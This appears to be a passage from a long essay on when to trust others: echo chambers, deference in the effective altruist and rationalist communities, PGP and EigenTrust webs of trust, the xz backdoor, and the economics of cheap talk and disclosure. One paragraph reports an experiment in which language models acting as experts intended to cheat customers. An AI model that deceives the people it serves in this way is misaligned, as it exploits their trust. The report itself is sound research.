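Napolitano, in *Echo Chambers*, reviews several arguments that trusting one's own side can be rational. Regina Rini and Neil Levy argue that it is reasonable to trust people who share one's values, partly because one already thinks they are right about important questions. Begby adds that once people have chosen whom to count as equals, it is rational for them to trust those people more after further agreement and everyone else less after further disagreement. Jennifer Lackey defends bubbles by arguing that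 their members aren't mere copies of one another, since each judges a source before repeating it, and that a bubble of well-chosen sources can protect people from bad information.

By contrast, Worsnip argues that even honest reporters are biased in which stories they cover, and that people can detect those biases only by following sources with different politics. Yuval Avnur argues that echo chambers make people more prone to believe what they want to believe, and that this is a reason to doubt any belief formed in an echo chamber, even if the echo chamber is reliable.

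Much of this dispute depends on what "irrational" means. If it means having incoherent beliefs, members of an echo chamber can be rational, just as the newcomer who trusted a fortune-teller could be. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to think most people around them were corrupt and untrustworthy. That person's beliefs were true, even though they had the same structure as the beliefs of people in an echo chamber.

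The teenager does go wrong by a stricter standard. Bayes' rule gives the same final credence whatever order the evidence arrives in. If the teenager would have rejected the group's beliefs after seeing the same evidence in a different order, the early evidence has had too much influence. The teenager has probably used the group's beliefs to judge outsiders without using what outsiders say to judge the group. This mistake is very common, and it would be harsh to blame a teenager for it.

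Nguyen's way out is a "social epistemic reboot", in which people suspend all their beliefs about whom to trust and start again by giving every source the same tentative trust. This would remove the effect of the order in which they encountered their sources, but it is very demanding, and someone who sees no problem has no reason to try it. Derek Black, who was raised to be a leader of the American white nationalist movement, did something similar over several years. It began when Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Outside evidence could have no effect until Stevenson had earned Black's trust.

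### How one community argued about deferring to itself

The effective altruist and rationalist communities overlap, and both have discussed these problems unusually openly. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and the rationalist community formed around blogs about clear thinking. Both communities hold uncommon beliefs, especially about the danger from AI, and their members have to decide how far to trust one another about them.

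Chana Messinger, who worked on the movement's community health team, wrote about misplaced trust after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. Messinger argues that members read too much into signs of approval, such as a grant from a well-known funder. Funders often back projects that are unlikely to succeed, or support a project despite doubts about the people running it, and the public rarely hears about those doubts. A podcast invitation is no better a sign. One host replied to Messinger that a guest might be invited only because they were influential.

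Messinger also warns against assuming that people are trustworthy because one has heard nothing bad about them. Criticism can start a long argument or hurt someone unfairly, and much of it is confidential. Suppose 20% of organisations have a serious problem. If a member would hear about such a problem 90% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the chance that an organisation has one to about 2%. If the member would hear about it only 30% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the chance only to about 15%.

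Messinger mainly advises asking people directly what they think when a decision depends on it. People who pass on gossip should say how they know, when it happened and who told them, so that nobody counts the same story twice. Messinger doesn't know whether asking directly could work on a large scale, since well-informed people might get too many requests. It would also do little for newcomers who don't yet know whom to ask.

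The economist Philip Trammell asked whether members should trust the community's conclusions more than other people's. Trammell long thought that they shouldn't, because groups that defer to themselves tend to become echo chambers, but the community's early concern about Covid and AI prompted a search for a better rule. Trammell now suggests asking how an unusual belief arose. If members started with ordinary opinions and research changed their minds, that is a reason to move towards their view, but if they held the belief from the start, it is a reason to move away.

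Trammell gives an example in which half of a population are sceptics, who start with a credence of 1/3 in some claim, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. Everyone knows that a researcher has studied the claim. There was a 10% chance that the research would justify raising one's credence by 1/6, a 10% chance that it would justify lowering it by 1/6, and an 80% chance that it would show nothing. The researcher now has a credence of 1/2. An outsider can't tell whether the researcher is a sceptic who found support for the claim or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely. A sceptical outsider should therefore move only from 33% to 35%. But a sceptical insider who knows that the researcher used to be a sceptic should move to 50%, and one who knows that the researcher was always an enthusiast shouldn't move.

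This rule is stricter than the usual defence of insiders, which is that critics haven't studied the arguments. Trammell points out that critics know insiders have studied them, and that if the critics still aren't persuaded, this is itself some evidence against the insiders' view. Sikh scholars know the arguments for Sikhism better than anyone, but most people wouldn't accept that as a reason to defer to them about whether it is true.

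One commenter asked why a good record on unusual questions wouldn't be enough to justify trusting the community. Trammell answered that outsiders can see the record too, so insiders would need a reason to think they read it better. Another difficulty is that insiders learn the history of their beliefs mostly from one another. People who joined because they already found an idea plausible may wrongly remember that the arguments persuaded them. Trammell accepts that applying the rule takes a lot of judgement.

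The same commenter doubted that people should combine their own credences with other people's. Suppose you think a plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100, and you give both views equal weight. Averaging the chances and the payoffs separately gives 0.5 × $550 = $275. Averaging the expected earnings gives ($900 + $10)/2 = $455, which is the correct answer. The example shows that people should combine whole views instead of averaging each number separately, not that combined probabilities are useless. This is another reason to keep a record of one's own impression.

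The sharpest disagreement has been about deference to Yudkowsky. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* complains that a post in which he suggested that humanity was almost certain to die soon had a large impact despite offering little argument. It says that it is hard to imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much impact.

Benson-Tilsen blames such deference for the neglect of efforts to persuade the world not to build dangerous AI, and mainly wants people to admit when they are deferring. When asked in 2016 why they were working on decision theory, Benson-Tilsen gave a long technical justification, but now wishes they had answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that". Critics could then have responded to one person's opinion instead of what looked like a consensus. Benson-Tilsen sees the same problem in the widespread belief that AI will match human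 abilities within a decade, which many people may hold because a few prominent thinkers do.

Wei Dai thought that this missed the more obvious lesson, to defer less. Several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements had seemed wrong at the time to Wei Dai, who had said so publicly. Wei Dai suggested that people had confused being good at explaining the background to a problem with being good at choosing a strategy, and wanted to know why so few had noticed the mistakes.

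Benson-Tilsen replied that the essay did not defend deferring to Yudkowsky, but argued that doing so had gone badly even though he was the best strategist available. Benson-Tilsen had also told dozens of newcomers to defer less. But nobody can investigate everything, so people also need ways to limit the damage when they do defer. Wei Dai admitted to partly misreading the essay, but still thought it a poor example of unavoidable deference, since many of the people who deferred could have formed their own judgement.

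The two remedies solve different problems. If a hundred researchers admit they are all following one person, outsiders will know to count one opinion instead of a hundred. But all hundred are still working on the same thing, and if that person is wrong, they will all have wasted their effort. To prevent that, some of them need to investigate the strategy for themselves, as Wei Dai wanted, or at least support approaches that the person they follow has passed over.

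## Webs of trust: judging strangers through people who vouch for them

Sometimes the newcomer needs to rely on someone none of the neighbours has dealt with, such as a surveyor from another town. If a neighbour vouches for a builder and the builder vouches for the surveyor, a chain connects the newcomer to the surveyor. A network of such chains is a web of trust. The best-known one comes from encrypted email, which uses it for a much narrower purpose than finding reliable people.

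### How PGP's web of trust works

PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, gives each user two linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the user's public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The user can also sign messages with the private key, and anyone can check those signatures with the public key. The weak point is making sure that a public key belongs to the person it names. If an eavesdropper sends you a key labelled with a friend's name, you will unknowingly encrypt your messages to the eavesdropper.

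The handbook for GnuPG, a free program that does the same job, explains how to get a stranger's key through people one knows:

1. The newcomer meets the neighbour, checks the fingerprint of the neighbour's key (a short code computed from it) and signs the key. The signature asserts that this key belongs to this person.
2. The neighbour has done the same with the surveyor's key.
3. The newcomer tells the program how far to trust the neighbour's checking of other people's keys. The options are unknown, not at all, marginally and fully.
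4. The program works out which other keys to accept as valid.

By default, GnuPG accepts a key if the newcomer, one fully trusted person, or three marginally trusted people have signed it. The signers' own keys must be valid, and the path back to the newcomer's key can be at most five steps long.

In the handbook's example, a key is valid if two marginally trusted people have signed it. Alice has signed Blake's and Dharma's keys. Blake and Dharma have both signed Chloe's key, and Dharma and Chloe have signed Francis's. If Alice trusts only Dharma and Chloe, both marginally, Chloe's key has one signature that counts, from Dharma. Francis's key also has only Dharma's, because Chloe's signature doesn't count until her own key is valid. If Alice then decides to trust Blake marginally too, Chloe's key becomes valid. Chloe's signature now counts, so Francis's key becomes valid as well, although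 Blake never signed it.

Believing that a key is genuine is therefore different from trusting its owner to vouch for others. Alice can be certain that she has Blake's key and still think that he signs any key he is given. O'Reilly's *Trust, Validity, and Authority*, a chapter on PGP, warns that most people confuse the two. Neither is a judgment of the owner's honesty on other subjects. A valid key can prove that a message about a flood came from the contractor who sells flood walls, but the contractor may still be exaggerating the flood.

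### Long chains and shared links

Suppose each person in a chain has a 0.9 chance of having checked the next key properly, independently of the others. The chance that all four links in a four-link chain are sound is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. For five links, GnuPG's limit, it is about 0.59. For a five-link chain to have a 0.9 chance of being sound, each link would need a chance of about 0.98.

Extra chains help a great deal if they are separate. The chance that at least one of three independent four-link chains is sound is

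1 − (1 − 0.9⁴)³ ≈ 0.96.

But if all three begin with the same neighbour, the chance falls to

0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.9³)³] ≈ 0.88.

However many chains run through that neighbour, the figure can't rise above 0.9.

GnuPG's rule counts signatures without checking whether they are independent. If three marginally trusted people each independently make a mistake one time in five, all three will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But PGP users often sign keys at parties where everyone inspects everyone else's passport, so their errors can be correlated, because a single good forgery could fool all three signers.

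A broken chain can still lead to a genuine key, since most people are who they say they are. If it does so 95% of the time, the four-link chain leads to a genuine key about 98% of the time. That figure is reassuring only about accidental errors, because an attacker will look for the most careless signer.

### Whether trust passes from person to person

Checking a passport is much the same task at every link, but most other kinds of trust are more specific. In *Six degrees of separation* (2025), a comment on a Linux news site, neilbrown objects to webs of trust because trust isn't transitive. He trusts one person about food, another about music and a third as a judge of character. He thinks trust can pass along a chain in at most one of those cases, and only to a very limited extent.

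The objection is mostly right, because doing a job well, being honest and picking good people are different abilities. Suppose half of all surveyors are good. If one neighbour would recommend 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, about 82% of the surveyors they recommend will be good. If an equally honest neighbour would recommend 60% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones, the figure is only about 55%. The second neighbour might be an excellent plumber, but the newcomer can't tell from their plumbing how well they judge surveyors.

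Trust passes more easily within a subject, because a good surveyor will notice mistakes in another surveyor's work that a plumber would miss. But the surveyor may not be good at judging who else can pick surveyors, a skill that longer chains of vouching require.

The value of a long chain also depends on whom the bad judges recommend. Suppose a good judge recommends another good judge 80% of the time. If bad judges choose at random from a population that is half good, someone four recommendations away from a good judge is good about 72% of the time. But if bad judges recommend other bad judges 90% of the time, the figure falls to 49%, and it keeps falling towards a third as the chain gets longer.

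### EigenTrust

PGP leaves each user to decide whom to trust. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed calculating a reputation for everyone from everyone's ratings. They wanted to protect file-sharing networks, where users download files from strangers, some of whom send fakes. Their method assumes that trust is transitive, meaning that people who send genuine files will probably also rate others honestly.

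Each user subtracts their bad downloads from their good ones for every other user, and replaces negative totals with zero. They then divide by the sum of the totals, so that the trust they give out adds up to 1. Without this step, a cheat could award an accomplice a million points. A person's score is the trust they receive, weighted by the scores of the people who give it:

score of k = sum over every j of (score of j × share of j's trust that goes to k).

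Repeating the calculation gives everyone a score, even though each person's score depends on other people's scores. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo start with equal scores. Ada gives 80% of her trust to Ben and 20% to Cleo, Ben divides his equally between Ada and Cleo, and Cleo gives all of hers to Ada.

| Round | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
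| 2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Final | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

In the second round, for example, Ada gets half of Ben's 0.27 and all of Cleo's 0.23, for a total of 0.37. Ben and Cleo receive similar amounts of trust in the first round, but Ben finishes well ahead because all of his trust comes from Ada, who has the highest score. Mathematicians call a set of scores that the calculation leaves unchanged an eigenvector, which is where the algorithm gets its name.

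The scores are only relative. They always add up to 1, so three crooks who rated one another in the same pattern as three honest people would get the same scores.

Cheats can also exploit the circularity. Suppose Cleo recruits Dov, and the two give all their trust to each other. Trust from Ada and Ben still flows to Cleo, but none flows back, so the pair ends up with all of it. Kamvar and colleagues counter this by choosing a few users whom the designers have good reason to trust and returning a fixed fraction of all trust to them in every round. If Ada is the chosen user and the fraction is 20%, Cleo and Dov's share falls from 100% to about 56%. The share stays that high because Ada and Ben rate Cleo well. If they had given her no trust, the pair would have ended up with none, however highly Cleo and Dov rated each other.

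Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations. When 40% of users were malicious and colluding, about 87% of downloads were fakes without the algorithm and about 10% with it. Around half of the remaining fakes were honest users' mistakes. Malicious users did better by sending real files half the time, which raised the share of fakes to 28%. They could also split into two groups, with "spies" who sent only real files and used the reputation they earned to vouch for accomplices who sent only fakes. For every 500 real files supplied, this strategy spread about 5,000 fakes, twice as many as when each malicious user sent both kinds.

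The spies are honest about files but dishonest about people, which violates the algorithm's central assumption that users who are honest about one will be honest about the other. The remedy also depends on someone choosing the trusted users well, and the algorithm can't help with that.

EigenKarma, a prototype that volunteers were testing in a few online communities in early 2023, lets each user choose whom to trust. When users upvote a post, they start to trust its author a little and, through the author, the people the author has upvoted. There is no overall score, so two users can see different ratings for the same person. A million upvotes from fake accounts don't improve a writer's rating for a reader who has no connection to those accounts.

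People who discussed the prototype worried that it would encourage groupthink and shut out newcomers, because nobody has upvoted them yet. It could also expose private opinions, since someone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. Another problem is that people upvote posts for being funny or well written, which is weak evidence of whether the author judges other authors well.

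### How webs of trust fail

The easiest attack is to create fake identities, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. EigenTrust directs 10% of download requests to users with no reputation, so that newcomers can earn one. An attacker can fill that pool with thousands of invented users and discard each one after it has sent a single fake file. Genuine newcomers would then hardly ever be chosen. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making new accounts require some effort, for instance by asking people to read distorted text, but software can now read it too.

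PGP resists this attack better, because signatures from people the user doesn't trust have no effect on validity, but they can still do damage. In June 2019, attackers attached tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of two well-known PGP developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. They used public key servers, which let anyone add a signature to anyone's key and never deleted one. GnuPG stalled when it tried to process the signatures. Its developers then made the program ignore other people's signatures from key servers by default, which removed the easiest way to find a chain to a stranger.

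The most patient known attacker targeted xz Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. The project was open-source, so anyone could read its code and propose changes. In 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. According to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from the Linux Foundation project LF Decentralized Trust, Jia Tan took two years to become a maintainer.

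In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions of the compression software XZ Utils with a backdoor that could have let an attacker into a vast number of servers. *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?*, a post by Affinidi, which sells identity software, notes that no verification system caught it. The releases carried valid PGP signatures, which correctly showed that they came from Jia Tan. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by chance while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

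A long record of good work is weak evidence against an attacker like this, because the attacker does good work on purpose. It can even be evidence of sabotage. If one new contributor in 1,000 is a saboteur, and all saboteurs stay for two years but only 5% of honest volunteers do, then about one in 50 of those who stay is a saboteur. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that EigenTrust doesn't deal with a milder version of the problem, a user who sends one virus for every 99 good files. One bad program can do much more harm than a few bad songs among thousands.

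Trusting the right person isn't enough if someone else can use their account. In 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through a public library of JavaScript code by stealing developers' passwords and access codes, then publishing infected packages in their names.

### Vouching for programmers in the age of AI

AI has made code much easier to write, but somebody still has to review it. Until January 2026, the developer who wrote curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, paid people who reported security flaws. More than 15% of the reports used to be correct, but the figure fell below 5% in 2025, according to Chiang's *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026).

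In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the rules on AI-assisted work at 67 prominent projects and organisations. Forty mainly accepted such work under conditions, such as disclosure and a named human who answers for it. Another 14 mainly refused it, and 13 mainly applied the same quality standards as before. Some projects go further and accept no code from outsiders. In *PRs NOT Welcome*, MacManus (2026) reports that the maintainers of these projects prefer to use their own AI agents.

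In *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto argues that the effort of understanding a project and making a change used to keep out most unqualified people, but no longer does. He built a web of trust to address this problem. Trusted members vouch for contributors, and the project can automatically close proposals from anybody else. Members can also "denounce" people to block them. One project can import another's lists, so trust earned in one carries over to the other.

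Vouch works, and Hashimoto's terminal program Ghostty uses it, though he calls Vouch experimental. He later announced a version that lets a project keep a separate list of people who may vouch for others. PGP makes the same distinction between a valid key and an owner trusted to vouch for others.

In Vouch, unlike in PGP, a vouch has no fixed meaning, because each project decides whom to vouch for and why. One project might vouch for anyone who has politely introduced themselves, and another only for people who have contributed for a year. A project that imports both lists treats everyone on them alike. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by rosslazer, describes a website that collects every public list and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. In February 2026 the site was running, but its creator had not yet connected it to Vouch,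 which would let projects approve high scorers automatically. Automatic approval would reward anyone who got onto a popular project's carelessly kept list.

Researchers have also suggested reputations that carry over between projects. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) recommends studying how to design them without turning open source into a closed club. Another difficulty is that good contributors now also use AI heavily. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays a part in about 80% of the changes people send him, and says that most have gone from wrong to roughly right over the past year. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) concludes that reviewers need to know who sent each change and also need evidence about the change itself, such as test results.

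Chiang argues that restrictions on outsiders reduce the number of bad submissions but don't prevent attacks like the one on xz, which came through an account people already trusted. In October 2026, for example, the code-hosting site GitHub let projects exempt an account from their limits on open proposals if it was old enough or had enough accepted changes. Jia Tan's account would eventually have passed both tests. Chiang thinks projects mainly need more people to review code and tighter control over who can do what. A second reviewer with the power to stop a release might have caught the backdoor without judging Jia Tan's character.

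Few large groups still use PGP's own web. GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* describes the obstacles as social, because enough people have to use the program and sign one another's keys. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, are an exception. According to the *Kernel developer PGP keyring* page, a developer's key needs a signature from somebody already in the collection, so that every chain leads back to the same person, Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

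Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026), in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, say the kernel's system is neither scalable nor private, since anyone can see who has signed whose key. They propose digital credentials that prove someone is a real, unique person with real relationships, without revealing anything else about them. LF Decentralized Trust has released working code for these, but the kernel still relies on PGP. The credentials would make it harder to invent a crowd of supporters like the one that pressed Collin, but they wouldn't stop a real person who was willing to work honestly for two years first.

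### Tracing people's records and sources

*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes using AI to replace some vouching with records. One design, reliability tracking, would collect a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would compare the claims with original sources and the predictions with later events, and check whether the person kept the promises. Readers would see a separate score for each type, and perhaps a warning that someone was reliable on one topic but not another, so that they don't carry trust from one subject to the next.

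Forethought reports that early prototypes exist, and estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. The harder problems are vague statements, disputed facts, lawsuits and people who try to manipulate their scores. Someone who is right 80% of the time could raise their score to 89% by deleting half their mistakes. Forethought suggests tracking who deletes statements. It also suggests tracking who makes interesting claims, because people could score well by saying only what is obvious. As with spot checks, someone who does well on claims the software can check may not do as well on claims it can't.

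The other design, provenance tracing, is still only a sketch. Software would break a document into separate claims, trace each one through its citations to the original data or judgement, and rate every link. A reader could then see that three newspaper reports all rely on one press release (the shared-link problem), or that two studies cite only each other.

Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier, but warns that a language model's errors would build up along a chain. If the software reads each link correctly 97% of the time, it will trace a five-link chain without error only 86% of the time. The system would also be hard to start, because it would be most useful once it covered many documents. Even a perfect trace would end with someone's report of what they measured or saw, and readers would still have to decide whether to believe it.

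## When to believe a claim you cannot verify

Past results don't help a town judge a dam owner's claim that the dam upstream is sound. The claim is unverifiable for the town, which means that the listener can't check it with the access they have and with acceptable effort or expense, even if somebody else could. But the town can ask how much more likely the owner would be to call the dam sound if it were sound than if it weren't. Wei Dai recommended asking much the same about the consultants who vouched for Blu-ray's copy protection.

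Suppose the newcomer is thinking of buying a gas heater and has a credence of 0.70 that it is safe. The maker, who alone has seen the test results, says that it is. Makers say "safe" 98% of the time when a heater is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the newcomer's new credence is

(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.686 / 0.926 ≈ 0.74.

The maker's statement raises the newcomer's credence by only four percentage points, because the maker would probably have said the same about a dangerous heater. The statement would raise it to 0.95 only if makers called no more than 12% of unsafe heaters "safe". If the maker refused to call the heater safe, the newcomer's credence would change far more, falling to 0.19, because makers of safe heaters hardly ever refuse.

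The newcomer has to estimate the 80%, and the estimate depends on what stops makers of unsafe heaters from lying.

### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can check it. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) explains that cheap talk conveys no information if the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. If some phrase made buyers more willing to buy, every seller would use it, and buyers would learn to ignore it.

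Cheap talk can be informative if the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model, in which such a speaker can credibly give a range but not an exact figure. Suppose a mayor knows how far the river will rise above its banks, and residents think any height from 0 to 10 feet is equally likely. Residents want to prepare for the true height, while the mayor wants them to prepare for one foot more. For both, the harm from missing their target is proportional to the square of the miss. If residents believed exact figures, the mayor would add a foot to each, and if they learned to subtract that foot, the mayor would add two.

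But the mayor can credibly say whether the rise will be above or below 3 feet. Residents then prepare for the middle of the range, which is 1.5 feet or 6.5. If the true height is exactly 3 feet, the mayor wants them to prepare for 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5. If it is lower, the mayor would rather they prepare for 1.5 feet than 6.5, and so has no reason to exaggerate. If the mayor wanted only half a foot of extra preparation, three ranges would be credible (0 to 1.3 feet, 1.3 to 4.7 and 4.7 to 10). If the mayor wanted 2.5 or more extra feet, residents could learn nothing from the mayor's statement. A vague statement from a biased source can therefore deserve more belief than a precise one.

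A buyer can sometimes believe a seller about which of two products is better, even if the seller only wants a sale. In Wolitzky's example, a buyer will buy at most one of two goods, and the seller earns the same from either. The seller therefore has no reason to lie, and telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky doubts that this result would hold if the seller had private reasons to prefer selling one of them, such as a higher commission.

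Statements against the speaker's interest are also easier to believe. A mayor who wants people to overprepare for floods is credible when announcing that the river will stay within its banks. But the speaker's interest can be hard to identify. A company that makes gas heaters seems to hurt its own sales by calling all gas heaters dangerous, but it may be about to launch an electric one.

### Signals the dishonest can't afford

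Some claims are credible because a dishonest speaker would lose more than they gained by making them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) gives the standard example. Suppose half the workers in a market are worth 1 to an employer and half are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Reaching 1.5 units therefore raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker only 0.75. Only the more productive workers get educated, so the employer can identify them by their education even if they learned nothing useful. The same happens for any threshold between 1 and 2.

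Education works as a signal because it is harder for one group to get than for the other. If it were equally hard for everyone to get, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

A warranty can work the same way. Suppose 1% of safe heaters and 20% of unsafe ones break down within five years, and the maker promises to pay $1,000 for each breakdown. The promise costs about $10 per safe heater and $200 per unsafe one. If buyers pay $100 more for a heater with the warranty, only makers of safe heaters gain by offering it. A glossy safety brochure costs both kinds of maker the same, so buyers can't use it to tell them apart.

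### Penalties for lies that come out later

A fine, like the loss of business for the dishonest contractor, deters only lies that might be discovered. Lying is therefore profitable on average when the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If a maker would gain $10 million by lying and faces a 10% chance of a $50 million fine, the expected fine is $5 million, which leaves an expected profit of $5 million.

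Suppose that without penalties, 80% of makers with an unsafe heater would call it safe, and that their gains from lying are spread evenly between zero and $20 million. The table shows how a $50 million fine would affect what the newcomer should believe, if makers care only about money and nobody fines an honest maker.

| Chance of detection | Expected fine for lying | Makers of unsafe heaters who still say "safe" | Newcomer's credence after hearing "safe" |
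|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 80% | 0.74 |
| 10% | $5 million | 60% | 0.79 |
| 30% | $15 million | 20% | 0.92 |

Tripling the fine to $150 million would have the same effect as tripling the chance of detection, if makers could pay it. A company with $30 million can't lose more than that, and one close to bankruptcy may have almost nothing to lose. The threat of a fine is also weaker if the executives who lied will have left before anyone finds out. It applies only to statements definite enough to be false, so a company that fears fines may replace "our heater passed every test" with "safety is our highest priority", which the newcomer should treat as cheap talk.

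*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes: cheap talk, where speakers can lie without consequence, and evidence that speakers can hide but not falsify. Claims backed by penalties for lying fall somewhere between the two.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested a strict form of liability in experimental markets, under which experts had to solve the customer's problem. Customers had either a big problem or a small one and didn't know which. Experts did know, and could provide an expensive treatment that solved both kinds or a cheap one that solved only small problems. When people played both roles, markets worked better with liability. Letting customers verify which treatment they had received didn't help, presumably because they still couldn't tell which one they had needed. When language models played both roles, no transactions succeeded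 without liability. The models acting as experts set high prices and intended to cheat, and the models acting as customers didn't trust them.

Under Erlei's rule, experts could not leave a problem unsolved, but a real company can do so and risk getting caught. The experiment is therefore better evidence for penalties that companies expect to pay than for penalties that courts rarely impose.

### What silence means

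Milgrom (1981) argues in *Good News and Bad News* that if a product's maker can show its test results but chooses not to, buyers should assume the worst. He credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

Suppose an official test scores each heater from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely. Makers can hide their scores but can't fake them.

1. If no maker showed its score, buyers would expect an average heater, with a score of 5.5. Makers with scores of 6 or more would do better by showing them.
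2. Silence would then mean a score between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so makers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too.
3. Silence would now mean a 1, 2 or 3. Makers with a 3 would want to show it, and after them the makers with a 2.
4. Only makers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their score, so buyers can treat any silent maker as having a 1.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom also considers buyers who have time to look at only a few of a product's many test results. The seller then shows the best ones, so if a company publishes three results out of twenty, buyers should assume that none of the other seventeen is better than the worst of those three.

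In practice, sellers often withhold information. Dranove and Jin (2010) discuss the reasons in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. Milgrom's argument assumes that disclosure is free and that buyers can tell when a seller is hiding something, but both assumptions are often false.

If disclosure costs money, makers with poor scores don't publish them. Suppose that publishing a score costs a maker as much as it would gain from one extra point. Makers that score 3 or less then have nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers should treat silence as a score of about 2, which is still bad but no longer the worst possible score.

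Buyers may also not know whether a seller has any evidence to show. As *Certification Design with Common Values* explains, the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers with bad results can then hide among those with none. If half of all makers have never had their heater tested, makers with scores of 1 to 4 will keep quiet, and buyers should treat silence as a score of about 4.6, which greatly benefits a maker with a 1. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about tests that are sometimes inconclusive. If a listener can find out that a test took place and gave a clear result, the seller can no longer hide a bad result this way, even if the listener never sees the result itself.

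Legitimate secrecy similarly makes silence weaker evidence. A company may black out part of an outside evaluator's report to protect a trade secret, or because the passage is embarrassing. Suppose the newcomer again starts with a credence of 0.70 that a heater is safe, and that makers of unsafe heaters always withhold their test data. If makers of safe heaters withhold theirs only 5% of the time, silence should lower the newcomer's credence to about 0.10. If they withhold it 40% of the time to keep their designs from competitors, the credence should fall only to 0.48. If they always withhold it, the credence should stay at 0.70.

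This gives companies a reason to be secretive even when the news is good. *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) describes informed speakers who withhold some good news along with the bad, so that listeners will be less suspicious of their silence later. A long habit of secrecy is therefore a weaker excuse for a company's silence than it looks, since the company may have adopted the habit for this purpose.

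Silence can even be a sign of quality. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a finding that restaurants with the best hygiene ratings don't display them, while those with fairly good ratings do, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. Perhaps the best restaurants expect customers to assume they are clean, but an unknown restaurant can't count on that.

People may not infer that withheld information is unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants with private information showed it when it was favourable and hid it when it wasn't. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the people hiding information predicted this fairly accurately. Most listeners should therefore probably be more suspicious of silence than they are, though less than Milgrom's buyers, who assume the worst.

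### Experts with something to gain

Philosophers who study testimony usually imagine a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to lie and no special expertise. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks this is the wrong model for much of modern life. He defines a "strategic expertise context" by four conditions:

- One side knows much less than the other, and both sides know it.
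- The difference comes from expertise.
- The expert's interests differ somewhat from the listener's.
- The difference gives the listener some reason not to trust the expert completely.

Patients, clients, voters and car owners often have to decide whether to believe an expert they cannot check. Experts are more likely to know the truth, but they also know that their expertise makes a lie harder for the listener to notice.

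Guerrero argues that in these contexts an expert's bare word can't justify a belief or give the listener knowledge. Even if the expert is honest, the listener could easily have met a dishonest one and believed them too. That is a plausible standard for knowledge, but testimony that fails it can still change a listener's credence. The maker's claim that the heater was safe raised the newcomer's credence from 0.70 to 0.74. That increase might settle a close decision, but it shouldn't settle whether to run the heater in a child's bedroom.

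Guerrero distinguishes four questions a listener may need to answer: whether the person is an expert, whether they are more expert than someone else, whether they sincerely believe what they are saying, and whether this statement is likely to be true. Credentials help mainly with the first two, since a dam owner may employ the country's best engineers and still have a reason to mislead the town.

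Disclosing a conflict of interest helps less than people hope. Guerrero would entirely ignore a claim that someone made only because a company paid them to, if the company would have paid whether or not it was true. By Bayes' rule, such a claim is no evidence, because the speaker was equally likely to make it either way. But listeners usually already know about the interest. Everybody knows that a heater maker wants to sell heaters, and hearing it again doesn't tell them whether this heater is safe.

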